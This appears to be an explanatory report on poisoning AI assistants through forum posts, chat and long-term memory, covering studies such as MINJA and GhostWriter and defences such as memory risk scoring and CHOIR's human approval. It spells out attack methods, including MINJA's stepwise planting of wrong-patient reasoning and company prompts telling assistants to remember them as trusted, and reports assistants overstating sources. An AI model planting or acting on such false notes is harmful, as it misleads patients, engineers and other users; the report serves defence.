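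How often an agent retrieves a forum page also depends on the search engine. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Reddit Continues To Decline* that Reddit now ranks for fewer Google queries, so retrieval rates might be lower if the experiment were repeated.

### What the reports told their readers

The Cornell researchers counted how often a report cited the poisoned page, but not how often its wording revealed that a claim was based on a forum post. Their paper prints nine examples of poisoned output. In eight, a numbered reference after the claim leads to the page with the planted text. In all nine, the sentence making the claim omits that it came from a comment by an unknown person. One example describes the invented restaurant Sol Azteca as "highly recommended", and readers would see that the recommendation came from Reddit only if they checked the web address.

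In the ninth example, the citations were also wrong. OmniThink described Sol Azteca as a local favourite but cited the websites of two other restaurants, so a reader who followed those links would not have found the planted comment.

In another example, Co-STORM presented one person's claim as the experience of several. The writer of the planted comment said they had tried a compound, found it disappointing and switched to another, which was invented. According to the clean report on the first compound, 19% of users did not find it effective. In the poisoned report, Co-STORM added that some of these users had switched to the invented compound for better results.

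Nine examples chosen by the researchers can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a list of references is not enough for readers to judge a claim. If the sentence had begun "One Reddit user wrote that", readers would have known how much weight to give it without opening a link.

### The sources that models prefer

*Whose Facts Win?*, which found that models prefer claims from governments and newspapers to claims from individuals, tested 13 openly available models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting claims. Each pair described an invented person, building or other subject in two tables that differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. The researchers invented the subjects so that a model could not already know the answer, and invented the sources so that no real newspaper's reputation would affect the result. They then measured how far naming the sources moved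 the model's answer:

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

P(A) is the probability that the model gives to the answer in table A. Suppose a model is undecided between 10 bar and 16 bar when neither has a source, and gives 10 bar a probability of 60% once it knows that one figure comes from the manual and the other from a chat user. Its source preference is then 10 percentage points in favour of the manual. (These figures are invented, and the study did not include manuals.)

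Eleven of the 13 models favoured institutions over individuals. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An attacker could exploit the tendency to favour accounts with more followers by buying followers.

Asking a model which sources it trusts is an unreliable way to predict which ones it will follow. When the researchers asked models which of two sources was more credible, the answers contradicted the models' earlier choices in 38 of 195 comparisons. An organisation can therefore learn more about how its assistant treats chat messages by giving it conflicting passages and checking which one it follows than by asking it.

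*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) used real sources instead. The researchers showed 12 models two news stories with the same content but different publishers' names, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. They ran similar tests with research papers and online shops. Larger models had stronger preferences, some of which were sensible. For example, the models chose papers labelled as coming from a leading medical journal 96% of the time when the topic was medicine but 19% when it was computer vision.

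However, the preferences depended on how the source's name was written. GPT-4.1-Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time when given its full name, but only 53% when given its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could also gain preference by picking a name that resembles a trusted one. They also found that telling the models to disregard the source mostly failed.

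These questions asked for a judgement between equally good texts, so they do not show that a model would accept a false statement from a trusted publisher. Together with *Whose Facts Win?*, they suggest that models roughly favour sources that deserve trust, but rely on whatever label they are given to identify them. If the label is missing, as with the invented plant, or forged, as with Ask Astro, this preference gives no protection.

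### When repetition outweighs a better source

*Whose Facts Win?* compared one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, repeated in three ways. Even with correct labels, repeating the claim was enough to reverse the preference for the government source.

| Arrangement of the social media claim | Average shift from the result without repetition | Source the models then favoured |
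|---|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media user |
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media users |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |

A claim should become more believable when a second person supports it, but not when the first person's statement is repeated. The models responded far more to repetition. Showing the same user's table again shifted their answers by 30 percentage points, while naming an extra user shifted them by about 6. In the valve example, a 30-point shift would reduce the probability of answering 10 bar from 60% to 30% without any new evidence.

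This matters on public platforms, where users constantly repost and quote each other. The Thompson joke spread as copied text, and the repetition may have made it look like a well-documented event, though nobody has tested this on Grok. Colleagues create the same problem on a smaller scale in chat when they quote a message before replying to it. Repeating a planted instruction had no such consistent effect in the network-log test, so the result may apply to factual claims but not to commands.

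The researchers told the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition, which helped, but in most cases not enough to restore the original order of preference. It worked better to retrain a small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and also instruct it to consider credibility. When government and social media sources conflicted, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the model still favoured the government source.

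Removing duplicates before the model reads them would have solved the problem in this test, since the tables were identical. It would also have removed many copies of the joke about Thompson. But reworded copies would get through, as they did in the PoisonedRAG experiment, and careless removal could discard matching accounts from independent witnesses.

In this deliberately simple experiment, the models chose between two fixed answers without step-by-step reasoning, and nothing about the subject made one answer more plausible. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and none came from the leading commercial families. A stronger model that can reason about where each passage came from might do better, but the study provides no evidence either way.

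### Why not leave informal sources out?

The simplest protection is to block sites where anyone can post. When the Cornell researchers tried this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages retrieved fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and a language model's score for the quality of the reports dropped from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. That loss is small compared with the benefit of stopping the attack, though the paper's abstract describes the defence as degrading quality. The researchers argue, plausibly but without measuring it, that their scores mainly reflect how well the model writes and barely capture the loss of first-hand experience.

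Screening individual posts is less drastic, but a filter for unnatural language would have removed the wrong texts because the planted advertisements were more fluent than the genuine posts.

One argument for keeping informal sources is speed. People who see an accident or lose their internet connection can post about it before a newspaper or the company has confirmed anything. Musk wanted this speed from Grok, which is a reasonable aim. Ben Smith, the editor-in-chief of the news site Semafor, told Kantrowitz that he used to go to Twitter for news and commentary.

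Some knowledge also never reaches an official document. Google wrote in its post explaining the glue answer that forums are often "a great source of authentic, first-hand information". Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, makes the same argument in The Indian Express' *‘AI Overviews yet to make positive impact’*, though his company earns money by licensing users' posts. Argonne's staff could learn from their own chat which question about an alignment problem was still open.

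Official sources also have their own interests. One of the Cornell topics was how to cancel a contract with the internet provider Xfinity. The company knows its procedure best, but it gains nothing by making cancellation easy, so customers who have been through it may give more useful advice. *Whose Facts Win?* makes the general point that lobbyists can influence institutions and that individuals are sometimes more credible, so a model that always sided with the institution would repeat its mistakes.

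However, AI systems may not be good at finding the first-hand accounts that justify the risk. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an audit in which Reddit's own AI search selected formal and highly upvoted comments more often, while the language of personal experience appeared less often in its selections. A confidently written advertisement with votes from a few fake accounts would fit that pattern better than a clumsy report from someone who had used the product.

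These studies also don't measure how often a forum post is the first or only record of something true, so nobody can yet compare the benefit of using such posts numerically with the attack's 18% to 37% success rates. Whether to use them has to depend on the question. If an organisation is responsible for recording a fact, such as a valve's pressure limit or the dose of a medicine, an informal post adds little when the official record is available and can do serious harm when the post is wrong. A post that contradicts the official record may still be worth showing to the person who maintains that record.

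Informal posts are often the best evidence of what people have seen or experienced. The message "V-204 pressure gauge is stuck again" is useful because it comes from somebody standing next to the gauge. An assistant can safely pass it on if it says that one colleague reported this, gives the date and does not present the report as established fact. Grok could have treated the posts about Thompson the same way.

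The hardest questions are those that only informal sources answer, as was true of most of the supplement questions. An assistant that refuses to use those sources cannot answer, but if it does use them, it may be relying on nothing more than a joke or an advertisement. Where a mistake could injure someone, it is better for the assistant to say that it found only unverified posts and make no recommendation.

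## False entries in an assistant's long-term memory

Many assistants now have a long-term memory, a store of notes that they write during one conversation and search during later ones. If an assistant reads an unverified post while answering a question and saves a false claim from it, that note can change an answer weeks later, when the user has forgotten the post. Planting such notes on purpose is called memory poisoning.

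### How a false note gets saved and used

A RAG knowledge base mostly contains texts that people wrote, whereas an assistant's memory contains what the assistant has recorded from them. Assistants save, for example, a user's preferred writing style, details of past projects and rules the user has told them to follow (Microsoft, 2026). *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes assistants that also handle email and calendars. When a message arrives, the assistant reads it and saves the full text, a summary, separate facts or a record of the steps it took, depending on its design. It retrieves these notes for later requests much as a RAG system retrieves passages.

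Suppose a technician at the invented plant asks such an assistant to summarise the maintenance channel, and it saves the note "V-204: maximum pressure 16 bar". Three weeks later he asks it to draft a test plan for the valve, and it fills in 16 bar from memory. Deleting the chat message in the meantime would not have helped, as with Ask Astro's stored copies. The note also omits the word "now", which hinted at a recent change, and unless the software recorded the source, nothing shows that the figure came from chat.

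Torres and colleagues measured how often assistants save false notes and act on them, using an attack they call GhostWriter. The attacker has no access to the assistant but sends its owner an email or calendar invitation, for example one claiming that a colleague's email address has changed. The researchers tried 16 such scenarios on five memory systems, each running on four language models. The assistants saved about 98% of the false notes and later acted on them about 60% of the time. The least vulnerable system, ExpeL, treats its notes as examples of earlier work rather than as established facts.

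When the researchers asked a GPT model to look for planted instructions, it flagged 85% of the messages written as orders but only 6% of those written as statements of fact or polite requests. A detector trained for this task flagged none of either kind.

The memories in this test covered only one simulated working week, and the researchers did not test the false notes over further weeks of use. Newer notes might displace an old false one, or the assistant might merge it with others, so the 60% figure is weak evidence of what happens after a long delay.

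### MINJA: planting records by asking questions

A user of the assistant can poison its memory without sending any emails. Dong, Xu and colleagues showed this in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (NeurIPS 2025) with an attack called MINJA, which requires a memory that all users share. The assistants they attacked store past questions with the reasoning that followed, and use the records most similar to each new question as worked examples.

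In one version, the attacker wants anyone who asks about patient A to receive the data of patient B.

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about patient A and adds that A's data is now saved under B, so the assistant should refer to B.
2. The assistant repeats this claim as the first step of its reasoning, looks up patient B, and stores the question and the reasoning as a record.
3. The attacker asks again with a shorter addition. The assistant retrieves the earlier record as an example and writes the same false step with less prompting.
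4. After several rounds, the attacker can leave out the addition altogether. The memory now holds an ordinary question about A, followed by reasoning that leads to B.
5. A doctor asks about patient A. The retriever selects the planted record because the two questions are alike, and the model copies its reasoning.

At the plant, an attacker could use the same method to make the assistant look up V-240 whenever somebody asked about V-204. The assistant would then give the correct pressure limit for the wrong valve, so the attacker would not need to put a false pressure in its memory.

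In each setting, Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs, such as two patients or two products. In the table, attack success is the share of later questions about the victim's subject where the assistant followed the attacker's reasoning.

| Task | Model | Records planted | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records (MIMIC-III): wrong patient | GPT-4 | 95.6% | 57.0% |
| Health records (eICU): wrong medicine | GPT-4 | 98.5% | 90.0% |
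| Online shopping: wrong product | GPT-4 | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Online shopping: wrong product | GPT-4o | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions: wrong answer | GPT-4 | 100% | 68.9% |
| Multiple-choice questions: wrong answer | GPT-4o | 100% | 68.9% |

The averages are 98.2% for planting false entries and 76.8% for attack success. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* gives consistent figures, above 95% and above 70%, but attributes them to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B, which are the models from a later study of health-record assistants.

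The most important assumption is that users share one memory. This is plausible in a hospital or a plant, where one person's solution can help the next. If each user has a separate memory, the attacker must first get into the victim's account, for instance by stealing a password, as Dong and colleagues suggest.

### How correct records weaken the attack

Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's questions with 30 to 50 ordinary ones to imitate normal use, but none of the ordinary questions were about the victim's patient, medicine or product. So when the doctor asked about patient A, the attacker's records were the only ones about A.

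In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) considered these conditions idealised and repeated the attack with correct records already in memory. They used one pair of patients, one question (how long the patient's last stay in intensive care was) and 50 wordings of the attacker's addition. The memory held only six correct records, two of them about the patient.

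| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| Six correct records | 3 | about 6% | 0% |
| Six correct records | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| Six correct records | 10 | 38% | 27% |

(The attacker planted two records in the first two rows and four in the others. Sunil and colleagues found that this increase alone made no significant difference.)

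Retrieving more records helped the attacker here, although it had weakened PoisonedRAG, where the extra passages were mostly genuine. Here there were six correct records and four planted ones, so an assistant that retrieved ten was probably reading the entire memory, including planted records that a stricter search would have left out.

Sunil and colleagues conclude that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, where the memory might hold millions of records. Their evidence is too limited to support this, because they tested only one question on small models, and their assistant measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another, which favours records containing the same patient number. In earlier tests, Dong and colleagues increased the number of ordinary questions from 25 to 100, and attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% in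 the wrong-patient test, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% for medicines and from 98.9% to 97.8% for shopping.

The two studies are consistent if the number of correct records about the same subject matters more than the size of the memory. As with chat messages, rarely discussed subjects would then be the most vulnerable to false entries, even in a very large memory.

### Companies that ask to be remembered

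Outside the laboratory, the best-documented attempts come from marketing. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

In February 2026, Microsoft reported over 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health and finance. Its security researchers found them by reviewing AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. One of the companies sold security products. Promoters of free software for adding the buttons describe it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

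Microsoft did not report how many of these attempts succeeded, including how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or how many later answers changed. It said that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes the strongest evidence of an effect, a demonstration screenshot in which an assistant has saved an invented website as its user's preferred source of productivity advice. The screenshot shows that at least one assistant would save such a note, but not that the note altered a recommendation. Microsoft's account of a finance chief who commits millions on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

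Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has saved a site as authoritative may give extra weight to the comments and forum posts on it. If so, a company that planted such a memory for its own benefit would also give more influence to anyone who could post on its site. Microsoft reports no test of this, though it would fit the preference for trusted labels that other researchers have measured.

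Microsoft calls the technique widespread, but IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* cites David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia in reporting that attackers are not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to because they concern different groups. Every case Microsoft found involved a real company promoting itself, not hackers or scammers. Marketers are evidently trying the technique, but there is little public evidence that criminals are.

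Neither account measures how common memory poisoning is. Kasabji gave a judgement but no count, and 31 companies found through email links cannot represent the whole web. Criminal attempts may also be harder to find. Microsoft advises security teams to search links for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", but an email with a false bank account number can work without those words or a link to an assistant.

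### Forcepoint's proposal: check a note before saving it

In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan gives the invented example of a web page whose hidden text names "ABC Travel Support" as the official emergency booking provider. An assistant reads the page, saves the claim and recommends the fake provider a month later, when its user's flight is cancelled. In August 2026 the security company Forcepoint proposed treating each new note in an assistant's memory as untrusted until a program has checked it.

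Under the proposal, the system stores each note with its source, the type of source, the date, and whether the user has confirmed it. A program then adds up risk points.

| Signal | Effect on the risk score |
|---|---|
| Source | Low risk for official documentation, medium for Slack or Teams, high for an unknown web page (no points given) |
| Wording meant to shape future behaviour, such as "from now on" | +30 |
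| A contact, supplier or web domain new to the organisation | +30 |
| Contradiction of an existing note | +40, and the system holds the note until the user confirms it |
| Sensitive subject, such as banking details or emergency contacts | +20 |

A note with a high score may be rejected, quarantined, marked as untrusted or shown to the user for confirmation.

The scheme is better suited to catching the fake travel provider than the false pressure limit. "Max pressure for V-204 is 16 bar now" contains no suspicious wording or new contact, and pressure limits are not among the sensitive subjects Faizan lists. If the note came from Teams, its source would count as medium risk. Only the contradiction check would be likely to stop it, and only if the memory already contained the 10 bar limit.

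That check also protects whichever note came first. If the assistant had saved 16 bar before it read the manual, the correct figure would trigger the warning. The plant could avoid this by comparing new notes with the controlled manual as well as with older notes. Sunil and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, where the system could use a database that users cannot alter to check any claim that a patient's data has moved.

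Recording the source of each note also has weaknesses. When a user clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, the company's text arrives as the user's own prompt, so the system might well record the user as the source and trust the note more. Even an accurate record of who wrote a note does not guarantee that the note is true. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) makes this point about cryptographic signatures.

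Forcepoint sells security for AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in both the problem and the remedy. It advertises the research under the heading "Working Exploits, Not Theory", but Faizan calls his example "a concept, not a full-fledged attack scenario". His evidence is a short program that simulates two assistants reading the fake travel page. One repeats the false advice and the other warns the user. The program uses no language model and leaves out the contradiction check. It also saves the note unchecked and scores it when the assistant retrieves it.

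The simulated defence adds 25 points for each of four kinds of wording it finds in a note, plus 25 if the user has not confirmed the note. It blocks any note that scores 50 or more. The planted travel note scores 100, but a legitimate, unconfirmed note that the Corporate Travel Portal is the official travel provider would score 75 and also be blocked. The false message about V-204 would score only 25 and pass. For any note that passes, the program begins its answer with "Based on verified memory", even if nobody has verified the note.

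### Tests of similar checks

Torres and colleagues provide better evidence, because they tested related checks against actual attacks. In the strictest version of their defence, AM-Sentry, a language model gives each proposed note seven marks between 0 and 1, where higher is safer. If the mark for potential harm is below 0.6, the system rejects the note at once. Otherwise it combines the other six:

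F = 0.6 × (sensitivity + source) / 2 + 0.4 × (consistency + informativeness + verifiability + usefulness) / 4

The system rejects the note if F is below 0.4. A second model then looks for signs that the note manipulated the first.

With GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this reduced the proportion of false notes that were saved to an average of 15%. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, 77% were still saved. A second check at retrieval cut the whole attack's success rate to below 12% for the first three models and to 20% for Llama. The assistants remained almost as useful on a set of ordinary office tasks. However, the attackers did not know about the defence, and Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition.

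The results do not show that contradiction checks work, because consistency contributes at most 0.1 to F. Suppose the false note about V-204 passes the harm test and gets 0.8 for coming from a colleague, 0 for consistency, 0 for verifiability and 1 for everything else. These marks are invented, apart from the 0.8 that AM-Sentry assigns to internal contacts. F is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.74, which is well above the limit. Without the contradiction, F would be 0.84. Forcepoint's rule, which holds any conflicting note for confirmation, would give the contradiction far more influence, but nobody has tested it.

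Sunil and colleagues tried a different trust score, based partly on a model's own assessment, and it failed in opposite ways with two models. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 notes it considered, so the assistant remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 notes with a perfect score of 1.0, including 54 that were planted. A later check of the scores could not have removed those 54 because they already had the highest possible score.

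Asking a model to spot MINJA's questions is no more dependable. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o flag anything potentially risky. In the wrong-patient test, it caught 123 of 135 malicious questions but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones. In the shopping test, it raised no false alarms but caught only 53 of 135 malicious questions.

Microsoft (2026) has since described how it protects Copilot's memory. Copilot screens text for planted instructions before saving it, compares each explicit request to save a note with what the user asked for, and logs changes for security staff. Microsoft gives no success rates. Like other filters for planted instructions, these protections might let a plain false statement through.

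### Who should confirm a note

User confirmation is the most useful part of Forcepoint's proposal because automatic checks cannot determine which of two plausible figures is right. A user could also confirm an honest change that an automatic rule might reject, such as the supervisor's temporary limit of 16 bar.

But the user may be the wrong person to ask. Microsoft notes that assistants usually update their memory at a different time from the conversation, so the question may come up when the user no longer has the source in view. A technician who sees "Save 16 bar as the limit for V-204?" probably asked the assistant because he didn't know the limit. He could give a better answer if the assistant showed him both figures with their sources and dates.

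In a shared memory, asking the user to confirm a record may give no protection. The MINJA attack is designed for assistants that use feedback from users to help decide which records to keep, and during the attack, the user giving that feedback is the attacker. A note that will affect other people's answers needs approval from someone else, preferably a person responsible for the subject.

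## CHOIR: people approve what chat adds to the knowledge base

An organisation can also require such approval before a claim enters the knowledge base that everyone searches, as CHOIR, a Slack chatbot from Virginia Tech, does. CHOIR answers only from a group's written documents, so a statement in a channel cannot change its answers until somebody proposes it as an edit and a manager accepts it. Ericsson's and Argonne's assistants take in chat without this step. *CHOIR* (Lee, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a month of its use in four university research labs, where the manager was the professor who ran the lab.

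### From question to edit

The first *CHOIR* paper, a short design study from earlier in 2025, calls the three roles questioner, requester and manager. If the invented plant used the later version of CHOIR, the message about V-204 would pass through those roles as follows.

1. A technician (the questioner) asks for the valve's maximum pressure. CHOIR answers 10 bar and links to the manual. He has heard that the limit changed, so he shares the exchange in a channel.
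2. Somebody replies, "Max pressure for V-204 is 16 bar now." CHOIR still answers 10 bar, because the reply is only chat.
3. A colleague (the requester) thinks the reply is worth keeping and mentions CHOIR in the thread. A language model reads the ten most recent messages and drafts an update, which the requester can correct before submitting it.
4. The engineer in charge of the manual (the manager) receives the draft with the requester's name and a link to the discussion. He can decline it, reword it, or view the proposed change in the document with deletions and additions marked.
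5. If he applies the change, CHOIR starts answering 16 bar. If he declines, it keeps answering 10 bar. The channel shows what he decided.

The manager is the only safeguard here, because Lee and colleagues instructed the model that drafts the edit to prefer knowledge from chat wherever it contradicts the document. They assumed that chat is more current, which makes sense for a lab handbook that goes out of date quickly. But in the valve example, the engineer receives a finished edit with 10 crossed out and 16 in its place, though he can at least see from the crossed-out figure that there is a conflict.

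But the name on the draft may mislead the engineer, because it is the requester's, and the requester may be repeating someone else's claim. The model is instructed to leave out who said what, so a contractor's false statement could reach the engineer under the name of a colleague he trusts, unless he follows the link.

The first paper describes a lab whose policy was to decide three months before a deadline whether to submit a paper. Two members agreed in chat that one month sounded safer, and CHOIR drafted the change. It kept the rest of the paragraph, including a remark that the timeline might sound "insanely long" and an explanation of why writing takes that much time. A professor who read the whole paragraph would notice that the new figure no longer fitted the reasons, but a table of pressure limits has no such explanation to check a changed number against.

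### Four labs in the summer of 2025

The four labs were all in technical fields. The abstract gives 21 participants, but the participant list has 22: four professors, one of them an author of the paper, and 18 students. They asked 107 questions. CHOIR answered 45 (42%) from the documents and could not answer the rest. Admitting only approved text limits what CHOIR can answer, although two labs started with almost no documentation and would presumably get more answers as it grew.

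The documents changed 38 times during the month.

| Lab | Edits made directly in the documents | Edits made through CHOIR | Words added through CHOIR | Words removed through CHOIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 261 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 109 | 1 |
| 4 (run by an author) | 7 | 6 | 348 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 11 | 718 | 3 |

The last column matters most for the approval step. The 11 accepted edits removed three words in total, so the professors were nearly always adding new information and rarely choosing between an old statement and a new one.

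Lee and colleagues also don't report how many proposals the professors turned down. They write that professors incorporated the requests they received. Three students started five updates. Two of them were in lab 2, where the professor's own four requests match all four edits made through CHOIR. The students' requests there either overlapped with hers or never led to an edit.

The researchers built CHOIR to preserve knowledge and did not test it against planted messages in either paper. The field study included no deliberately false proposals for a professor to catch, so it shows that a small group will use an approval step, but not that the step keeps falsehoods out.

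### What the participants said

Students in three of the labs mostly asked CHOIR questions in private, often because they feared their questions would look stupid. As a result, two professors didn't know what their students were asking, or what the documents lacked. Students in lab 1, who said they knew each other well, asked all their questions in public. Their professor saw the gaps in the documents and made more edits than anyone else.

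The professors did not complain about approving edits, and one liked not having to write the text herself. But 11 edits in a month across four labs is a very light load, and the professor with the most to change skipped CHOIR and edited the files directly, which he found easier.

The students worried more about responsibility. One feared that a wrong answer "would stay in the database forever" and mislead everybody, and another held back for a similar reason. The researchers had expected the professor's approval to relieve this worry, but it did not. Someone who wants to mislead the group would not share it, so an approval queue may lose honest corrections from people who are unsure while still receiving deliberately false ones.

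The students' worry was reasonable. Once a manager approves a false claim, it becomes part of the official document, which CHOIR cites as its source. The claim then has more authority than it had as a chat message.

### Consent at Vespa and permission at Arizona State

In the summer of 2024, two interns at the search company Vespa built a bot that answers questions in the company's community Slack from past conversations and documentation. Solbakken and Berg explain in *A New Bot* that users choose whether the bot may index their messages. If they agree, each message goes into the index when they post it, and unlike in CHOIR, nobody reviews it first.

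Someone who posts a false message can consent to having it indexed. The consent requirement can also keep out corrections. If a colleague who has not agreed to indexing replies "no, still 10 bar", the bot stores the false claim without the reply. The published design also has no field for an author or a date. Readers can later affect a message's rank with thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, but in a busy channel a thumbs-up often means only "thanks" or "seen".

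Arizona State University's *Using Slack to Inform Your Gen AI* describes a chatbot that helps staff find database tables and reports. Its developers got approval from the owners and administrators of a Slack channel before copying it, and asked the channel's members about possible risks. They then removed names, selected about 1,200 threads and had a language model rewrite each thread as questions and answers. They told the model not to write that one person had said something, but to "just state the crux". The message about V-204 would become a plain answer of 16 bar.

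The owners had agreed to the use of their channel, which held about four years of conversation, but had not vouched for each statement in it. The developers checked a sample of 119 question-and-answer pairs and found problems in 18 (15%), such as missing reasoning or code. If the sample was typical, roughly 180 pairs in the full set had similar problems. Most of the problems came from the rewriting, so a pair that accurately repeated a colleague's mistake could have passed the check. The team also saw outdated threads as a significant risk, and proposed review by subject experts as a future improvement. For now, the chatbot gives a link and a time for each thread, and users have to check the answers themselves.

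Consent and permission rules determine whether an organisation may use somebody's words. This matters for privacy and, increasingly, for contracts. The Letter Two (2026) reports that Slack changed its terms in 2025 to bar developers from indexing or permanently storing messages through its programming interface. Slack instead offers a live search, which leaves messages where they are and returns only what the user is allowed to see. None of these rules would have stopped the message about V-204, because its author was allowed to post it, the channel's owner was allowed to share it and the technician was allowed to read it.

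### How well reviewers catch errors

Requiring approval stops chat messages from entering the knowledge base automatically, and the best evidence that this helps comes from Wikipedia. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) examines 17 language editions that hold edits from new or anonymous users until a trusted editor approves them. The system was very effective at keeping low-quality edits from public view. It may have discouraged some people without accounts, but its effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most, and much less harmful than critics had expected.

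Those reviewers look for vandalism and obvious mistakes. A planted instruction would probably stand out to them too, but "16 bar" would not.

*SilentRetrieval* (2026) suggests that wording affects how suspicious people find a false text. Ten people with experience in language research rated 600 documents for suspiciousness. They flagged 56.7% of the passages from PoisonedRAG, which repeat the question before the false claim, but only 14.7% of the passages from a newer attack that reads more naturally. The raters were judging how a text looked, so an engineer who checks the text against the manual should do much better.

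The manager may be less inclined to do so when a program has already written the draft. In a small study of AI-made advertisements, *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), reviewers accepted 75% of the product faults that an AI judge showed them. When reviewers labelled ads without seeing the judge's findings, their labels supported only 46% of those findings. Reviewers who saw the findings may have accepted faults that were not there, or they may have noticed real ones they would otherwise have missed. Either way, seeing the suggestions seems to have changed their verdicts, and this is relevant to CHOIR because its managers always start from a suggestion.

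Repetition also wears reviewers down. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article by the AI company Anthropic, describes "approval fatigue" among users of its coding assistant, which asks for permission before it runs commands. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. A high rate is natural because most requests are harmless, and Anthropic published the figure while promoting an automatic alternative. The blog Hyrax relays more telling test results, in which people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, though users rejected 39% of whole plans.

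Checking properly also takes time. If comparing each chat thread with the official documents took two minutes (an invented but modest figure), one person would need about 139 hours to check Ericsson's 4,169 threads. AI drafts do not reliably shorten this kind of work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live trials almost always had to edit AI-written replies to patients before sending them, and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

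A named approver helps only if that person can judge the claim. In the CHOIR study, one professor added her students' answers to the documents on matters the students knew first-hand. In the plant, the manager of the manual may not know whether somebody fitted a stronger valve body last week. He would have to ask the person who did the work, which takes longer than clicking "apply".

### Reviewing only what could do harm

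Few routine approval requests get attention, which suggests asking less often. The plant could require approval only where a mistake could injure somebody or cost a lot of money, such as for pressure limits, medicine doses and bank details. Messages such as "V-204 pressure gauge is stuck again" could go in unreviewed, labelled as one colleague's report. Slack already lets administrators require approval before AI-generated content goes to an outside app, though this checks what leaves the system, not what enters it.

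Somebody then has to decide which messages need review. Wikipedia sorts by author, which is simple, but messages from a stolen account with a good record would skip review. The plant could sort by subject and hold any message that contains both a valve tag and a pressure. This rule catches "Max pressure for V-204 is 16 bar now" but misses "you can run 204 at sixteen". An automatic check for contradictions might catch the second message and would also show the reviewer which passage of the manual to open.

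Requiring approval can still delay urgent warnings. Suppose an inspector finds a crack and writes, "Keep V-204 under 6 bar until further notice." If the responsible engineer is off shift, a strict approval rule means the assistant will keep answering 10 bar all night, even though the unreviewed message could prevent an accident. The plant could instead show messages that lower a limit immediately, beside the approved figure and marked as unconfirmed, and hold messages that raise a limit until the engineer approves them. A prankster could then delay work by posting false low limits, but that would be much less harmful than a burst valve.

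## Weighing reports by source and by agreement

Intelligence services often have to use reports that nobody can check in time, so they grade them instead of holding them for approval. NATO and the Five Eyes countries use the Admiralty system, which John Godfrey, head of British naval intelligence, reportedly devised around the time of the Second World War. It gives each report a letter for its source and a number for its content.

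| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends on the source's record, and the number depends on how well the report fits other information. Analysts are supposed to set the two grades independently, because a good source can be wrong and a poor one right. If the chief engineer wrote that V-204 could take 16 bar, the message might get B5. The same words from an unknown contractor might get F5. An F means only that the analyst has no record to go by, not that the source is bad, and most people in a large workplace channel would start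 with one.

Analysts don't apply the scales very consistently. Studies of military intelligence staff since the 1960s have found that the two grades tend to rise and fall together, and that officers read different probabilities into the same grade. The wording allows for this, because "usually reliable" could mean right seven times in ten or nineteen times in twenty.

A typical RAG system doesn't grade reports by source or by agreement. The retriever scores relevance, and the model's preference for official sources depends on the labels it receives.

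### Why governments and militaries are exposed

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) mainly argues that governments and militaries increasingly rely on data and models they do not fully control. Defence and intelligence agencies often adapt public models for their own use, so an attacker can influence a classified system without breaking into its network. Attackers can also poison the wikis, SharePoint sites and databases from which a system retrieves information. The Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), an Israeli research institute, published the memorandum in April 2026 with support from Israel's cyber directorate and defence ministry.

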